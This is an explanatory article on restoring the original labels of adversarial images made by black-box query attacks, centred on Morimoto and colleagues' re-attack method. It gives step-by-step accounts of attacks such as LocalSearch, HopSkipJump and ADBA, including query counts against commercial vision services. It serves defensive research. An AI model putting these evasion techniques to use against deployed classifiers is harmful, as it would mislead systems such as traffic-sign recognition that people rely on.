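# Restoring the correct label to adversarial examples made by black-box query attacks

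## What it means to rectify an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. People usually don't notice the change. Rectification means recovering the label the input had before the change. The defender has to do this from the changed input alone.

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in 2013 for images that fooled neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates similar results against simple spam filters to 2004. Most of the research since then concerns images, but classifiers of speech, text and malware are vulnerable too.

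### Scores, gradients and boundaries

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a list of pixel values, and returns one score for each label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) writes the score for label c as F_c(x). The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so one can read them as probabilities. The classifier's answer, C(x), is the label with the highest score. If a road-sign classifier scores a photograph 0.70 for "stop", 0.20 for "give way" and 0.10 for "speed limit", then C(x) is "stop".

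Suppose someone gradually alters the photograph until "stop" and "give way" both score 0.45. The image now lies on the decision boundary between the two labels, the set of inputs at which they tie for the top score. A classifier with a thousand labels has many such boundaries, and the nearest one to a given image may separate its label from another that a person would never confuse with it.

The gradient of a score gives, for each pixel value, how fast the score would rise if that value rose a little. Anyone who has the gradient knows which way to push every pixel. Each push can be tiny because the effects add up. If every pixel value shifts by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the "stop" score, the score falls, to a first approximation, by 0.01 times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. Even for a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, that sum has 3,072 terms.

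Researchers measure the change to an input, written δ, mainly with two norms. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The L∞ (L-infinity) norm is the largest change to any single value. With pixel values between 0 and 1, adding 0.01 to all 3,072 values gives a change with an L∞ norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 0.55. Adding 0.55 to only one value gives about the same L2 norm, but the L∞ norm rises to 0.55 and the change may show up as a coloured dot. "Perturbation size" below means the L2 norm unless another is named.

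With this notation the definition is short. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, define an adversarial example as

x' = x + δ, with C(x') ≠ C(x) and ‖δ‖ < ε,

where ε is a limit on the size of the perturbation in the chosen norm. Without the limit, a photograph of a cat would count as an adversarial version of a stop sign. The limit stands in for the requirement that a person should still see the same thing in both images, and it is a rough stand-in. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, point out that norms capture human perception poorly, and they asked human judges instead.

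### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the model and can compute its gradient and follow it. NIST calls this access a very strong assumption and explains that researchers make it mainly to test a system against the worst case.

A black-box attacker has no copy of the model and can usually only send it inputs and read its outputs. Score-based attacks use the confidence scores in those outputs. If a small change to the input moves the score for "stop" from 0.70 to 0.69, the attacker learns something about the gradient, and enough such trials yield a usable estimate of it. Other score-based attacks don't estimate the gradient and instead keep whichever trial change lowers the score most, as LocalSearch does with a few pixels at a time.

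Decision-based attacks use only the top label. Most trial changes therefore provide no information, because the label is "stop" whether its score is 0.70 or 0.46. The label becomes informative close to the decision boundary, where a slight change can flip it, so attacks such as HopSkipJump make most of their queries there.

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, makes adversarial examples for it with white-box methods, and relies on different models tending to fail on the same inputs. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026), this requires training data that closely resemble the target's, and it becomes expensive when the target is a large model. Some attackers query the target to train the substitute, but they still use the substitute's gradient to make the adversarial example.

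Attackers also differ in whether they accept any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or aim for a particular one (a targeted attack). Chen and colleagues express both goals as a margin that the attacker must raise above zero. In an untargeted attack, the margin is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the original label. For the photograph above, that is 0.20 − 0.70, or −0.50. In a targeted attack, it is the score of the chosen label minus the highest score among all the others. If the attacker chooses "speed limit", the margin starts at 0.10 − 0.70, or −0.60. Targeted attacks generally need larger perturbations for this reason. Morimoto and colleagues expected targeted adversarial examples to be harder to rectify, and more so when the target label initially ranked lower.

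### Why attacks by query matter

Companies increasingly offer classifiers as online services without disclosing their code or architecture. Attackers have to fool these services without access to either, which is the main reason Morimoto and colleagues give for studying black-box attacks. Which attacks are possible depends on what the service returns. Panebianco and colleagues observe that computer-vision services often return confidence scores for the few most likely labels, whereas many other AI services return only the label.

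The number of queries also matters because providers charge for them, limit their rate and can look for long runs of nearly identical inputs. Chen and colleagues reported that Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the strongest score-based attacks need only dozens of queries, while decision-based attacks need thousands. Lee and colleagues put the upper end for decision-based attacks at tens of thousands. These figures suggest that a provider could gain a good deal of protection by truncating its scores or adding noise to them, which Lee and colleagues call an easy remedy.

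Hiding the scores now looks like a much weaker protection than it did a few years ago. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attack that uses only labels. In tests on four commercial image-labelling services, including Google Cloud Vision, it needed about 10 to 20 queries, while the strongest earlier method needed tens or hundreds. These counts are not strictly comparable with the ones above, because some attacks stop as soon as they change the label within a fixed L∞ limit, while others, such as HopSkipJump, keep querying to shrink the perturbation.

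There is less evidence that criminals use query attacks. NIST cites a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without running any optimization. The case for defending against query attacks rests mostly on research showing that they are feasible.

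### From rejecting to rectifying

Many defences only detect adversarial examples and reject them. This may be enough for a spam filter or a face-recognition gate, since the system can ask for another input.

Morimoto and colleagues give the example of a stop sign that an attacker has altered so that a self-driving car misclassifies it. If a detector catches the attack and discards the classification, the car has no label to act on and drives past the place where it should have stopped. Making the car stop whenever the detector rejects a sign would create another problem, because an attacker could then alter a speed-limit sign to halt the car in moving traffic. To behave properly in both cases, the car needs the label the sign had before the attack.

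NIST records that researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers, but earlier attacks often did much worse on the commercial systems in production cars, perhaps because those systems store recognized signs by location. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97% success rate on commercial vehicles when testers cleared the system's memory before each run. The cars' displays showed a speed limit or a "Children Crossing" warning after the cars passed a fake sign. However, fake roadside signs are quite different from small perturbations found by query, so the stop sign example is more useful as an argument about what a defence should output than as evidence of the threat to cars.

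Morimoto and colleagues credit the definition of the task to *Rectifying adversarial inputs using XAI techniques*, a 2022 conference paper in which Kao, Chen and colleagues argued that a car can neither discard an input nor wait for a slow correction. The paper's method changes the pixels that an explanation technique marks as important, and its experiments cover only white-box attacks. Akhtar, Liu and Mian had already used the term "rectifier" in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), where they paired one with a "detector" to deal with single perturbations that fool a classifier on almost any image. In the same year, Chen, Meng and colleagues proposed in *ReabsNet* to revise the inputs that a detector flags to recover their true labels.

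"The label before the attack" can mean the classifier's label for the clean image or the correct label, and these differ when the classifier was already wrong. Akhtar and colleagues explicitly require only that the classifier give the rectified image the same label as the clean image. If the classifier mistook the clean stop sign for a give-way sign, a perfect rectifier in this sense restores the give-way label. Kao and colleagues exclude such cases by defining an adversarial example as one made from an input on which the classifier agreed with a human judge.

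Two other kinds of defence try to produce the correct label without a detector. Adversarial training, the usual form of robust training, adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. NIST counts it among the few defences that have remained effective, but it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy on clean inputs somewhat. Input transformation applies JPEG compression, blurring or a similar operation to every input without changing the model. This distorts clean inputs as well as adversarial ones, and an operation designed for images does not work for speech. A rectifier placed behind a detector processes only the inputs that the detector flags, and the rest go to the classifier unchanged.

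That advantage depends on the detector, and good detectors are hard to come by. Kao and colleagues simply assumed one. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed how much such an assumption contains. Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier with one extra answer, "reject", and calls it robust at distance ε if it labels the clean input correctly and either rejects or correctly labels everything within ε of it. From any such detector one can build a rectifier that works up to distance ε/2:

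1. Run the detector on the incoming input. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of it for a point that the detector accepts, and use the label of that point.

The search always succeeds when the attacker has moved the input by at most ε/2, because the clean original lies within the search radius and the detector accepts it. Any point the search finds is within ε/2 of the adversarial example and therefore within ε of the original, where every label the detector gives is correct. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

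For a neural network, the search in the second step is intractable, so the construction is not a practical defence. Tramèr used it to test whether the claims made for published detectors were plausible. For 12 of 14 detectors, the claims would have implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, which is a reason to doubt them. A detector that caught every adversarial example within ε would in principle already determine the original label for the smaller perturbations. A practical rectifier finds that label with little computation, but without the guarantee, since a shortcut may end at a point with the wrong label.

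A defender has full access to the model and can compute its gradient exactly, while a black-box attacker has to guess at it. However, the defender also has to guess at the original input, which the attacker knows. Experiments are needed to show whether the defender's access to the model makes up for this. Performance is usually measured by the rectification success rate, which is the share of successful adversarial examples whose original label the rectifier recovers. The conditions for measuring it vary from study to study.

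## Where query attacks leave their adversarial examples

Two distances describe where an adversarial example lies. The perturbation size is its distance from the original input. The boundary distance is its distance from the nearest point of the decision boundary, which is the length of the smallest change that would remove its wrong label. A defender can estimate the boundary distance by searching around the example, but can't measure the perturbation size without the original.

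The boundary distance is never larger than the perturbation size, because the straight line from the adversarial example back to the original must cross the boundary where the label changes. But it can be much smaller. For example, if an attacker moves a photograph of a stop sign 5 units in a straight line and the label changes to "give way" after 4.99 units, the result is 5 units from the original but at most 0.01 from the boundary. If the label had changed after 3 units, the boundary distance could be as large as 2.

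An adversarial example's distance from the boundary depends mostly on when the attack stops. An attack that stops at the first wrong label overshoots the boundary by up to the length of its last step. An attack that then searches back towards the original can remove nearly all of this overshoot and make the perturbation smaller, but the search requires extra queries. Morimoto and colleagues expected examples far from the boundary to be harder to rectify. The two black-box attacks in their experiments, LocalSearch and HopSkipJump, have opposite stopping rules.

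### LocalSearch

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, first showed that changing one randomly chosen pixel is often enough to fool a classifier of small images, provided the new value may lie outside the valid range. LocalSearch is their score-based attack for finding a small set of pixels that works within the range. It proceeds in rounds:

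1. The attack picks 10% of the pixel positions at random as candidates.
2. For each candidate, it makes a trial copy of the current image with a strong change to that pixel alone, and reads the true label's score.
3. It keeps the five pixels whose trial changes lower this score most, and alters them in the current image.
4. If the true label no longer has the top score, the attack stops. Otherwise the pixels in small squares around those five become the new candidates, and the attack returns to the second step, for at most 150 rounds.

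The alteration in the third step multiplies each pixel value by 1.5 and wraps the result around if it leaves the valid range. On a scale from −1 to 1, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.75, but 0.8 would become 1.2, so the attack subtracts 2 and the bright value becomes a dark one, −0.8. These jumps make the steps long. Five colour pixels have 15 values, and if each lies between 0 and 1, one round can move the image by up to √15, or about 3.9 units.

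The label changes somewhere along the last of these steps, so that step's length is an upper limit on the boundary distance. LocalSearch does not look for the exact point where this happens, shrink the last change, or undo earlier changes that turned out to be unnecessary.

The scores that Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report give a rough idea of the overshoot. In one of their networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, successful adversarial examples had a mean top score of 0.74. That leaves at most 0.26 for the runner-up, so the wrong label led by at least 0.48 on average, which is well past the boundary in terms of score. Another CIFAR-10 network gave a mean of only 0.47, and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, the means were about 0.3. Examples with scores that low could be close to the boundary, where the top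 two labels tie and neither can score above 0.5. The overshoot may therefore depend a good deal on the network.

The effect of the stopping rule is clearer in a variant of the attack that stops only when the true label has dropped out of the top k labels (k = 1 is the ordinary attack). On CIFAR-10, raising k from 1 to 2 increased the mean top score from 0.72 to 0.89 and the share of altered pixels from 3.2% to 6.3%. Raising k to 4 increased the score only to 0.90. The attack succeeded less often at higher k, so these averages cover different images, but the jump at k = 2 is large.

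LocalSearch follows the gradient only loosely. On ImageNet, about 23% of the pixels it altered were among the 10% to which the true label's score was most sensitive, compared with the 10% expected from random choice.

### HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump uses only labels and approaches the boundary from the other side. It starts with an image that the model already labels differently from the original and moves it towards the original. For untargeted attacks, Chen and colleagues made the starting image by blending the original with increasing amounts of random noise until the label changed. For targeted attacks, they used a photograph from the target class. Both kinds of starting image are far from the original, so the attack repeats three operations to bring them closer.

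The first operation is a binary search along the line between the current image and the original. The attack queries the midpoint, keeps the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeats. It stops when the remaining piece is shorter than a fraction θ of the whole line, and it returns the end of that piece with the wrong label. For the L2 norm the published tolerance is

θ = d^(−3/2),

where d is the number of values in the input. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and θ is about 0.000006, which takes 18 halvings. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and θ is about 0.00000002, which takes 26. Even if the line is 50 units long, the search ends less than a millionth of a unit from the boundary.

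Next, the attack estimates the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary at that point. It draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B of length 1 and queries the points at a small distance ρ from the boundary point x_t in each of these directions. Write φ = 1 if the queried point has a label the attacker wants and φ = −1 if it does not, and φ̄ for the average of the B answers. The estimate is

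v = 1/(B − 1) · Σ (φ(x_t + ρu_b) − φ̄) u_b,

with the sum running over all B directions. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the queried points fall on each side. The formula adds the directions that lead to a wrong label and subtracts the others. Their sideways parts cancel out on average, and the part along the normal remains. Subtracting φ̄ reduces the noise when the answers are uneven. B starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

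HopSkipJump needs the very small tolerance because this estimate only works close to the boundary. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every random direction runs nearly parallel to the boundary, so a query at distance ρ from x_t is only about ρ/√d closer to the boundary or further from it. If x_t is much further from the boundary than that, nearly all the queries return the same label and the attacker learns almost nothing about the normal. Chen and colleagues set ρ to the length of the search line divided by d, which makes ρ/√d equal to d^(−3/2) times the length of the line, exactly the tolerance of the binary search.

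In the third operation, the attack takes a step along v, deeper into the region of the wrong label. If the step would land on a point with the correct label, the attack halves it. The next binary search runs from this new position toward the original and usually meets the boundary closer to the original than before. Progress ends when the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. A version with access to the exact gradient provably converges to such a point for a classifier with two labels, under smoothness conditions. The point need not be the closest one on the whole boundary.

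After the last round, the attack performs one more binary search, so the example it returns lies almost exactly on the boundary whether it has run for 1,000 queries or 20,000. More queries mainly reduce the perturbation size. On ImageNet, the median size for untargeted attacks fell from 9.75 after 1,000 queries to 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000.

Two things limit this precision in practice. Rounding the colours of an ImageNet photograph to the usual 256 levels moves it by about 0.44 units, so an example saved as an ordinary image file may end up on either side of the boundary. Randomness in the classifier's answers also interferes with the binary search. When Chen and colleagues attacked a defence that classifies by a vote among randomly altered copies, convergence became unstable and they raised the tolerance to 0.01. That is about 220 times the normal value for MNIST, the collection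 of 28-by-28 greyscale digits they used in this test. They also suggest that a classifier could hinder such attacks, which all depend on queries near the boundary, by answering "unknown" when its confidence is low.

### Boundary Attack and Square Attack

HopSkipJump grew out of Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2017. Boundary Attack also starts from an image with a wrong label. It tries random changes that would bring the image closer to the original and keeps each one only if the label is still wrong. The image gradually moves along the boundary towards the original.

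As Chen and colleagues describe it, Boundary Attack has no binary search with a fixed tolerance in each round. Its examples should still end up near the boundary, because every discarded proposal shows that the boundary is no further away than the length of the proposed step. The method is slow because it makes little use of discarded proposals, whereas HopSkipJump uses both adversarial and non-adversarial answers to estimate the boundary's normal. After 5,000 queries on ImageNet, the median perturbation size was 31.95 for Boundary Attack and 2.30 for HopSkipJump. After 20,000 queries, the figures were 2.71 and 0.84.

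Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2020, is score-based. It changes random square patches of the image, keeps a change if the scores move in the attacker's favour, and, like LocalSearch, stops as soon as the label is wrong. It differs from LocalSearch in using the whole permitted perturbation from the start. In the L∞ version, nearly every pixel value is changed by the maximum amount allowed, so the perturbation size shows what limit the attacker chose but almost nothing about where the boundary is.

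### How large the perturbations were

Morimoto and colleagues measured the perturbation size for 1,000 adversarial examples from each combination of attack and dataset. They ran the attacks with the default settings of Foolbox, an open-source library, and counted only successful attacks on images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. The table gives the mean L2 norms. For comparison, it includes the Carlini–Wagner attack, a white-box method that tries to minimize the perturbation.

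| Dataset | LocalSearch | HopSkipJump | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.147 | 1.591 | 1.398 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.756 | 0.468 | 0.157 |
| ImageNet | 6.369 | 23.074 | 0.154 |

LocalSearch produced large perturbations on all three datasets because it changes a few pixels by a lot. Its ImageNet figure probably describes the images that were easier to attack. Morimoto and colleagues used VGG-19 for ImageNet, and in Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's original tests, LocalSearch fooled a VGG-19 on only about half of the images the network had classified correctly.

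On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the HopSkipJump perturbations were about 4 and 12 times smaller than those of LocalSearch. On ImageNet, their mean of 23.074 is about 150 times the Carlini–Wagner figure and far above the medians that Chen and colleagues reported, even the one after only 1,000 queries. The attack probably often failed to converge. Morimoto and colleagues say more cautiously that the large norms may reflect occasional failures. We can't tell from the mean how many runs failed, because it would also be about 23 if three quarters of them had ended at 1 unit and the rest at 89.

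Later tests suggest that failures on ImageNet are common. In *ADBA* (2025), Wang, Zuo and colleagues gave HopSkipJump 10,000 queries per image and counted a success if it changed the label within an L∞ limit of 0.05. It succeeded on 12.7% to 29.5% of images, depending on the classifier, with the highest rate on VGG-19. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports similar rates for ResNet-50 under the same limit, 20.5% with a budget of 500 queries and 21.0% with 5,000. Ten times as many queries made almost no difference, so many of the runs were probably stuck.

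These results are hard to reconcile with the original ones. Chen and colleagues found a median L∞ norm of 0.017 on a ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so more than half of their attacks would have met the 0.05 limit. Differences in the implementation or the starting images could explain the gap, but the cause is unclear. The mean of 23.074 therefore reflects particular runs of HopSkipJump more than what the method can achieve.

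A run that fails to converge still ends with a binary search, so its example can be both far from the original and close to the boundary. The ImageNet results are consistent with this. HopSkipJump's perturbations were more than three times as large as LocalSearch's, but on average a re-attack had to move HopSkipJump's examples no further than LocalSearch's to change their label.

### Newer attacks and the boundary

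Many recent decision-based attacks stop once they find a misclassified input within a fixed L∞ distance of the original, which removes one reason to locate the decision boundary precisely.

RayS, published in 2020, was an early attack of this type. It changes every pixel value by the same amount r, up or down, and looks for the pattern of ups and downs that needs the smallest r. To compare patterns, it still locates the boundary along each promising one by binary search, to within about 0.001. According to Wang and colleagues, each search takes about ten queries.

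Their own attack, ADBA, does not need most of this precision because it can compare two patterns at a single value of r. If one produces a wrong label there and the other does not, the first needs less change. ADBA makes two variants of its current best pattern, each with the signs flipped in a different block of pixels, and tests both at the current r. If neither produces a wrong label, it keeps the old pattern. If only one does, it adopts that one. If both do, it tries other values of r until only one does.

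Wang and colleagues also worked out the best value of r to try next. If a pattern gives a wrong label at the chosen r with probability a, and the two patterns behave independently, their results differ with probability 2a(1 − a). This is largest at a = 1/2, so the attack should choose the r at which half of all patterns would succeed. Each pair of queries then has an even chance of settling the comparison, which takes two pairs, or four queries, on average. In experiments, the version of ADBA that uses this rule used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per round. It fooled each of the six ImageNet classifiers on at least 99.5% of images, with an average of 198 to 686 queries.

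ADBA stops as soon as r is within the limit, when r is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary along the chosen pattern. Suppose the limit is 0.05, and both variants give a wrong label at r = 0.08 but only one does at r = 0.04. The attack adopts that variant and stops. The label may have changed at 0.039 or already at 0.01. If it changed at 0.01, the example lies 0.03 past the boundary in every pixel value, which for an ImageNet photograph is an L2 distance of up to 11.6 along that line. The nearest part of the boundary may be much closer in another direction. ADBA locates the boundary precisely only when two patterns are so similar in distance that it must narrow r to within 0.00001 to separate them.

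The 2026 attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* keeps this stopping rule but starts from a better pattern. It derives this pattern from the frequencies present in the image, without any queries, and then searches for the boundary along it. In tests on ResNet-50, such patterns changed the label at a mean r of 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's starting pattern. If the first search ends within the limit, the attack stops there, presumably close to the boundary. Otherwise it compares pairs of patterns much as ADBA does until r is small enough, and the published algorithm lists no final search for the boundary. Its examples therefore probably include some near the boundary and some well past it.

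Some newer attacks still follow HopSkipJump. One of them, TtBA, estimates the boundary's normal, so it has to find the boundary first. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports success rates within 1,000 queries of 32.5% for TtBA, 93.5% for ADBA and 97.5% for its own attack, on ResNet-50 with an L∞ limit of 0.05.

A defender therefore can't assume that a decision-based attack, which uses only the model's output labels, leaves its examples on the decision boundary. Morimoto and colleagues attribute their success against HopSkipJump partly to its binary search, and they didn't test any decision-based attack that stops at a size limit. Testing against LocalSearch is only a partial substitute. LocalSearch also stops without moving back toward the boundary, but it makes large changes to a few pixels instead of slightly changing every pixel as ADBA does.

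## Rectifying by attacking the example again

The rectifier that Morimoto and colleagues propose alters an adversarial example to lower the score of its current label, checking the label after each change. When the label changes, the rectifier stops and returns the new label as its answer. It does not need the example's distance from the decision boundary. They call this a re-attack because it uses the same methods that attackers use to make adversarial examples. Morimoto, Akagaki and Ono (2023) presented an early version of the idea at a Japanese conference, in *An Attempt to Rectify Classification Results Using Vulnerability of Adversarial Examples*.

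HopSkipJump uses at least 100 queries per round to make a noisy estimate of the decision boundary's normal. The defender owns the model, so they can get comparable information without the noise from a single gradient computation.

The rectifier assumes that every input it receives is adversarial, so it can perturb each one as much as needed to change its label, without regard for clean inputs. It needs no training and no adjustment to a particular kind of data. However, it relies on the detector to pass it only adversarial inputs. If the detector flags a clean image that the classifier had labelled correctly, the re-attack pushes that image over a decision boundary too and returns a wrong label.

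Tramèr's construction for turning a detector into a rectifier searches every point within a certain radius. A re-attack is fast because it follows one path and accepts the first new label it finds, but we then need to explain why that label should be the original one.

### Why the original label comes back

Take a classifier with two labels, A and B, that decides by the sign of a linear function

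f(x) = w·x + b.

The label is A where f is positive and B where f is negative, and the boundary is where f is zero. The gradient of f is w everywhere, so f changes fastest along w. The distance from a point x to the boundary is therefore |f(x)|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

An attacker who starts from an input labelled B and wants the smallest perturbation moves it straight along w until f turns positive. The defender receives the result, labelled A, and computes the gradient of the loss for that label. The loss is −log F_A, which grows as A's score F_A falls. If F_A = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), the usual form for two labels, this gradient is

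−(1 − F_A) w.

The gradient used in the re-attack points along −w wherever the input lies, exactly opposite to the attack. Morimoto and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the perturbation. If δ* is the smallest perturbation that changes the label of x, then x + δ* lies barely past the boundary, and x + (1 − μ)δ* regains the original label for some very small μ. The re-attack therefore has to find the direction −δ* and the length μ‖δ*‖ without knowing x, and the gradient provides the direction.

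Most black-box attacks don't find the smallest perturbation, so it matters what happens when the perturbation is larger than necessary. Let f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and the original input be the origin, where f is −5 and the label is B. The vector w = (3, 4) has length 5, so the boundary is 1 unit from the origin. Suppose the attack can change only x₁, much as LocalSearch changes only a few pixels, and stops at (2, 0). There f is 1, so the label is A and the point lies 1/5 = 0.2 past the boundary.

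The re-attack moves along −w, in the direction (−0.6, −0.8). After 0.2 units it reaches (1.88, −0.16), where f = 5.64 − 0.64 − 5 = 0. Moving any further in this direction restores label B. The point is still almost 1.9 units from the origin, and x₂ now has a value that neither the original nor the adversarial example had. The cosine between the re-attack and the reversed attack, which points along (−1, 0), is 0.6. Reversing the attack would also have worked, but would have taken 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33 units. The re-attack doesn't need to retrace the attack's path because it only has to reach the region of the original label, not the original input.

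With just two labels, this calculation is unnecessary. If the input is adversarial and its label is now A, its original label was B. Re-attacking is useful when there are three or more labels, because the defender then has to choose among the others.

Consider a network that computes a raw score z_k for each label k and turns these into the scores F_k by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. For an adversarial example with present label y, the gradient of the loss −log F_y works out as

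∇L = Σ F_k (∇z_k − ∇z_y), summed over all labels k other than y.

Each bracket is the direction in which label k catches up with y fastest. The gradient combines these directions, weighting each by its label's current score. Suppose the wrong label scores 0.48, the original label 0.45 and all the others together 0.07. The original label then has 0.45/0.52, or 87%, of the weight, so the re-attack moves mostly toward its region. If the first attack has gone much further and the scores are 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06, the original label has only 40% of the weight.

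The derivation assumes that the adversarial example lies near the boundary with its original label, that no third label has a substantial score, and that the model is roughly linear between the example and that boundary. The first assumption makes the third more plausible, because a smooth function is closer to linear over a shorter distance. Morimoto and colleagues note that the direction need not be precise as long as it leads into the right region, and that rectification becomes harder the further an example departs from these conditions.

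### Three ways to re-attack

Any attack could be used for the re-attack. Morimoto and colleagues chose three simple white-box methods, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, to show that a more complex one was not needed.

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient only once. In its usual form it takes a single step of fixed size, but for the re-attack they added a search along the line:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the present label at the adversarial example, and keep only the sign of each entry.
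2. Add ε times these signs to the adversarial example, starting with a small ε.
3. If the label has not changed, increase ε and try again from the same starting point along the same line.
4. When the label changes, return the new one.

The published settings divide the range from 0 to 1 into 1,000 values of ε, so each try moves every pixel value by 0.001 more than the last. In the linear example, the signs are (−1, −1) and f falls by 7ε. The label changes at ε = 0.143, at the point (1.857, −0.143). This move has an L2 length of 0.202, just over the shortest possible length of 0.2.

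BIM, the basic iterative method, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each, so it can follow a curved boundary:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every value by 0.05 in the direction of its sign.
2. If any value is now more than 0.3 from where it stood in the adversarial example, move it back to that limit.
3. Repeat, for up to 10 steps.

The limit applies around the adversarial example because the defender does not have the original. A step of 0.05 is very coarse: on a CIFAR-10 image, it is an L2 distance of about 2.8. Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, the documentation of the library they used, explains how the method can still make small changes. By default, Foolbox uses 0.05 and 0.3 only as starting values, looks for better ones by binary search, and ends each run as soon as the label changes.

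DeepFool compares the other labels and heads for the one whose boundary seems nearest:

1. For each other label k, compute how far its raw score lies below that of the present label, and call this gap g_k. Compute also the difference between the gradients of the two scores, v_k = ∇z_k − ∇z_y.
2. Estimate the distance to the boundary with k as g_k/‖v_k‖, which would be exact for a linear model.
3. Choose the label with the smallest estimate and move by g_k v_k/‖v_k‖², which would lead exactly to the boundary if the model were linear.
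4. Repeat from the new point until the label changes, for at most 100 steps.

In the linear example, the gap is 1 and v is (−3, −4), so the first move is (−3, −4)/25 = (−0.12, −0.16). DeepFool reaches the boundary at (1.88, −0.16) in one step, and an implementation has to go slightly further to change the label. Each step requires a gradient for every candidate label, which would take a lot of computation with a thousand labels, so Foolbox uses only the ten most likely by default.

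Morimoto and colleagues' pseudocode does not match their text, which says a re-attack ends when the label changes. As printed, the FGSM loop continues while the label differs from the wrong one or while fewer than 1,000 steps have passed. It would therefore run for at least 1,000 steps and then continue until the wrong label returned. The DeepFool loop joins its two conditions with "or" where the text implies "and", so it would always take at least the full number of steps. These are probably misprints, because Foolbox describes FGSM as increasing the perturbation only until the label changes, and the re-attack distances in the paper are far too small for a loop that ignored the label.

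Some of those distances are too small for the published step size. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.001 gives an L2 distance of 0.055, but FGSM re-attacks on HopSkipJump examples moved CIFAR-10 images an average of only 0.0028. This suggests that the actual steps were about twenty times smaller than published, which anyone reproducing the results would need to know.

The upper limit on ε matters little unless it is very low. On CIFAR-10, FGSM re-attacks rectified 91.1% of the LocalSearch examples with a limit of 0.01, 0.1 or 1, and 91.4% with a limit of 10. With a limit of 0.001 the rate fell to 76.2%, presumably because some re-attacks ended before they reached any boundary. For HopSkipJump examples, the rate was at least 99.9% at every setting.

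### How often it worked on images

The main experiment covered three datasets and seven untargeted attacks: the black-box attacks LocalSearch and HopSkipJump, and the white-box attacks FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and JSMA. JSMA uses gradients to choose a few pixels to change. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Morimoto and colleagues built classifiers based on those in Kao and colleagues' study, and for ImageNet they used VGG-19, a network from 2014. They re-attacked the 1,000 adversarial examples from each combination of attack and dataset with FGSM, BIM and DeepFool separately. Each cell of the table gives the three rectification success rates in that order.

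| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.999 / 0.998 / 0.993 | 0.992 / 0.992 / 0.991 | 0.926 / 0.919 / 0.923 |
| BIM | 0.999 / 0.999 / 0.998 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 0.997 | 0.991 / 0.999 / 0.997 |
| DeepFool | 0.978 / 0.978 / 0.944 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.999 / 1.000 / 0.997 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 0.998 | 0.994 / 0.992 / 0.993 |
| JSMA | 0.993 / 0.995 / 0.987 | 0.994 / 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 0.998 / 0.998 |
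| LocalSearch | 0.938 / 0.937 / 0.939 | 0.911 / 0.911 / 0.913 | 0.981 / 0.989 / 0.987 |
| HopSkipJump | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 0.991 | 0.997 / 1.000 / 0.997 |

Re-attacking recovered the original label of at least 99.1% of the HopSkipJump examples on every dataset. In six of the nine combinations of dataset and re-attack, it never failed in 1,000 tries, which puts the underlying failure rate below about 0.3% for that classifier and those attack settings. HopSkipJump ends with a binary search, so its examples satisfy the first assumption almost perfectly.

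LocalSearch examples were harder to rectify, as Morimoto and colleagues had expected, with rates of about 0.94 on MNIST, 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 to 0.99 on ImageNet. They attribute the failures to the fact that LocalSearch doesn't search for the boundary. A smaller lead for the wrong label could explain why the rate was high on ImageNet, which has 999 wrong labels instead of nine. In Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's original tests, that lead was smaller on ImageNet than on one of their CIFAR-10 networks. The networks in the two studies differ, so this is only a plausible explanation.

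FGSM, a white-box attack, has the lowest rectification rates on ImageNet, at about 0.92, so the attacker's access to gradients does not determine how hard an example is to rectify.

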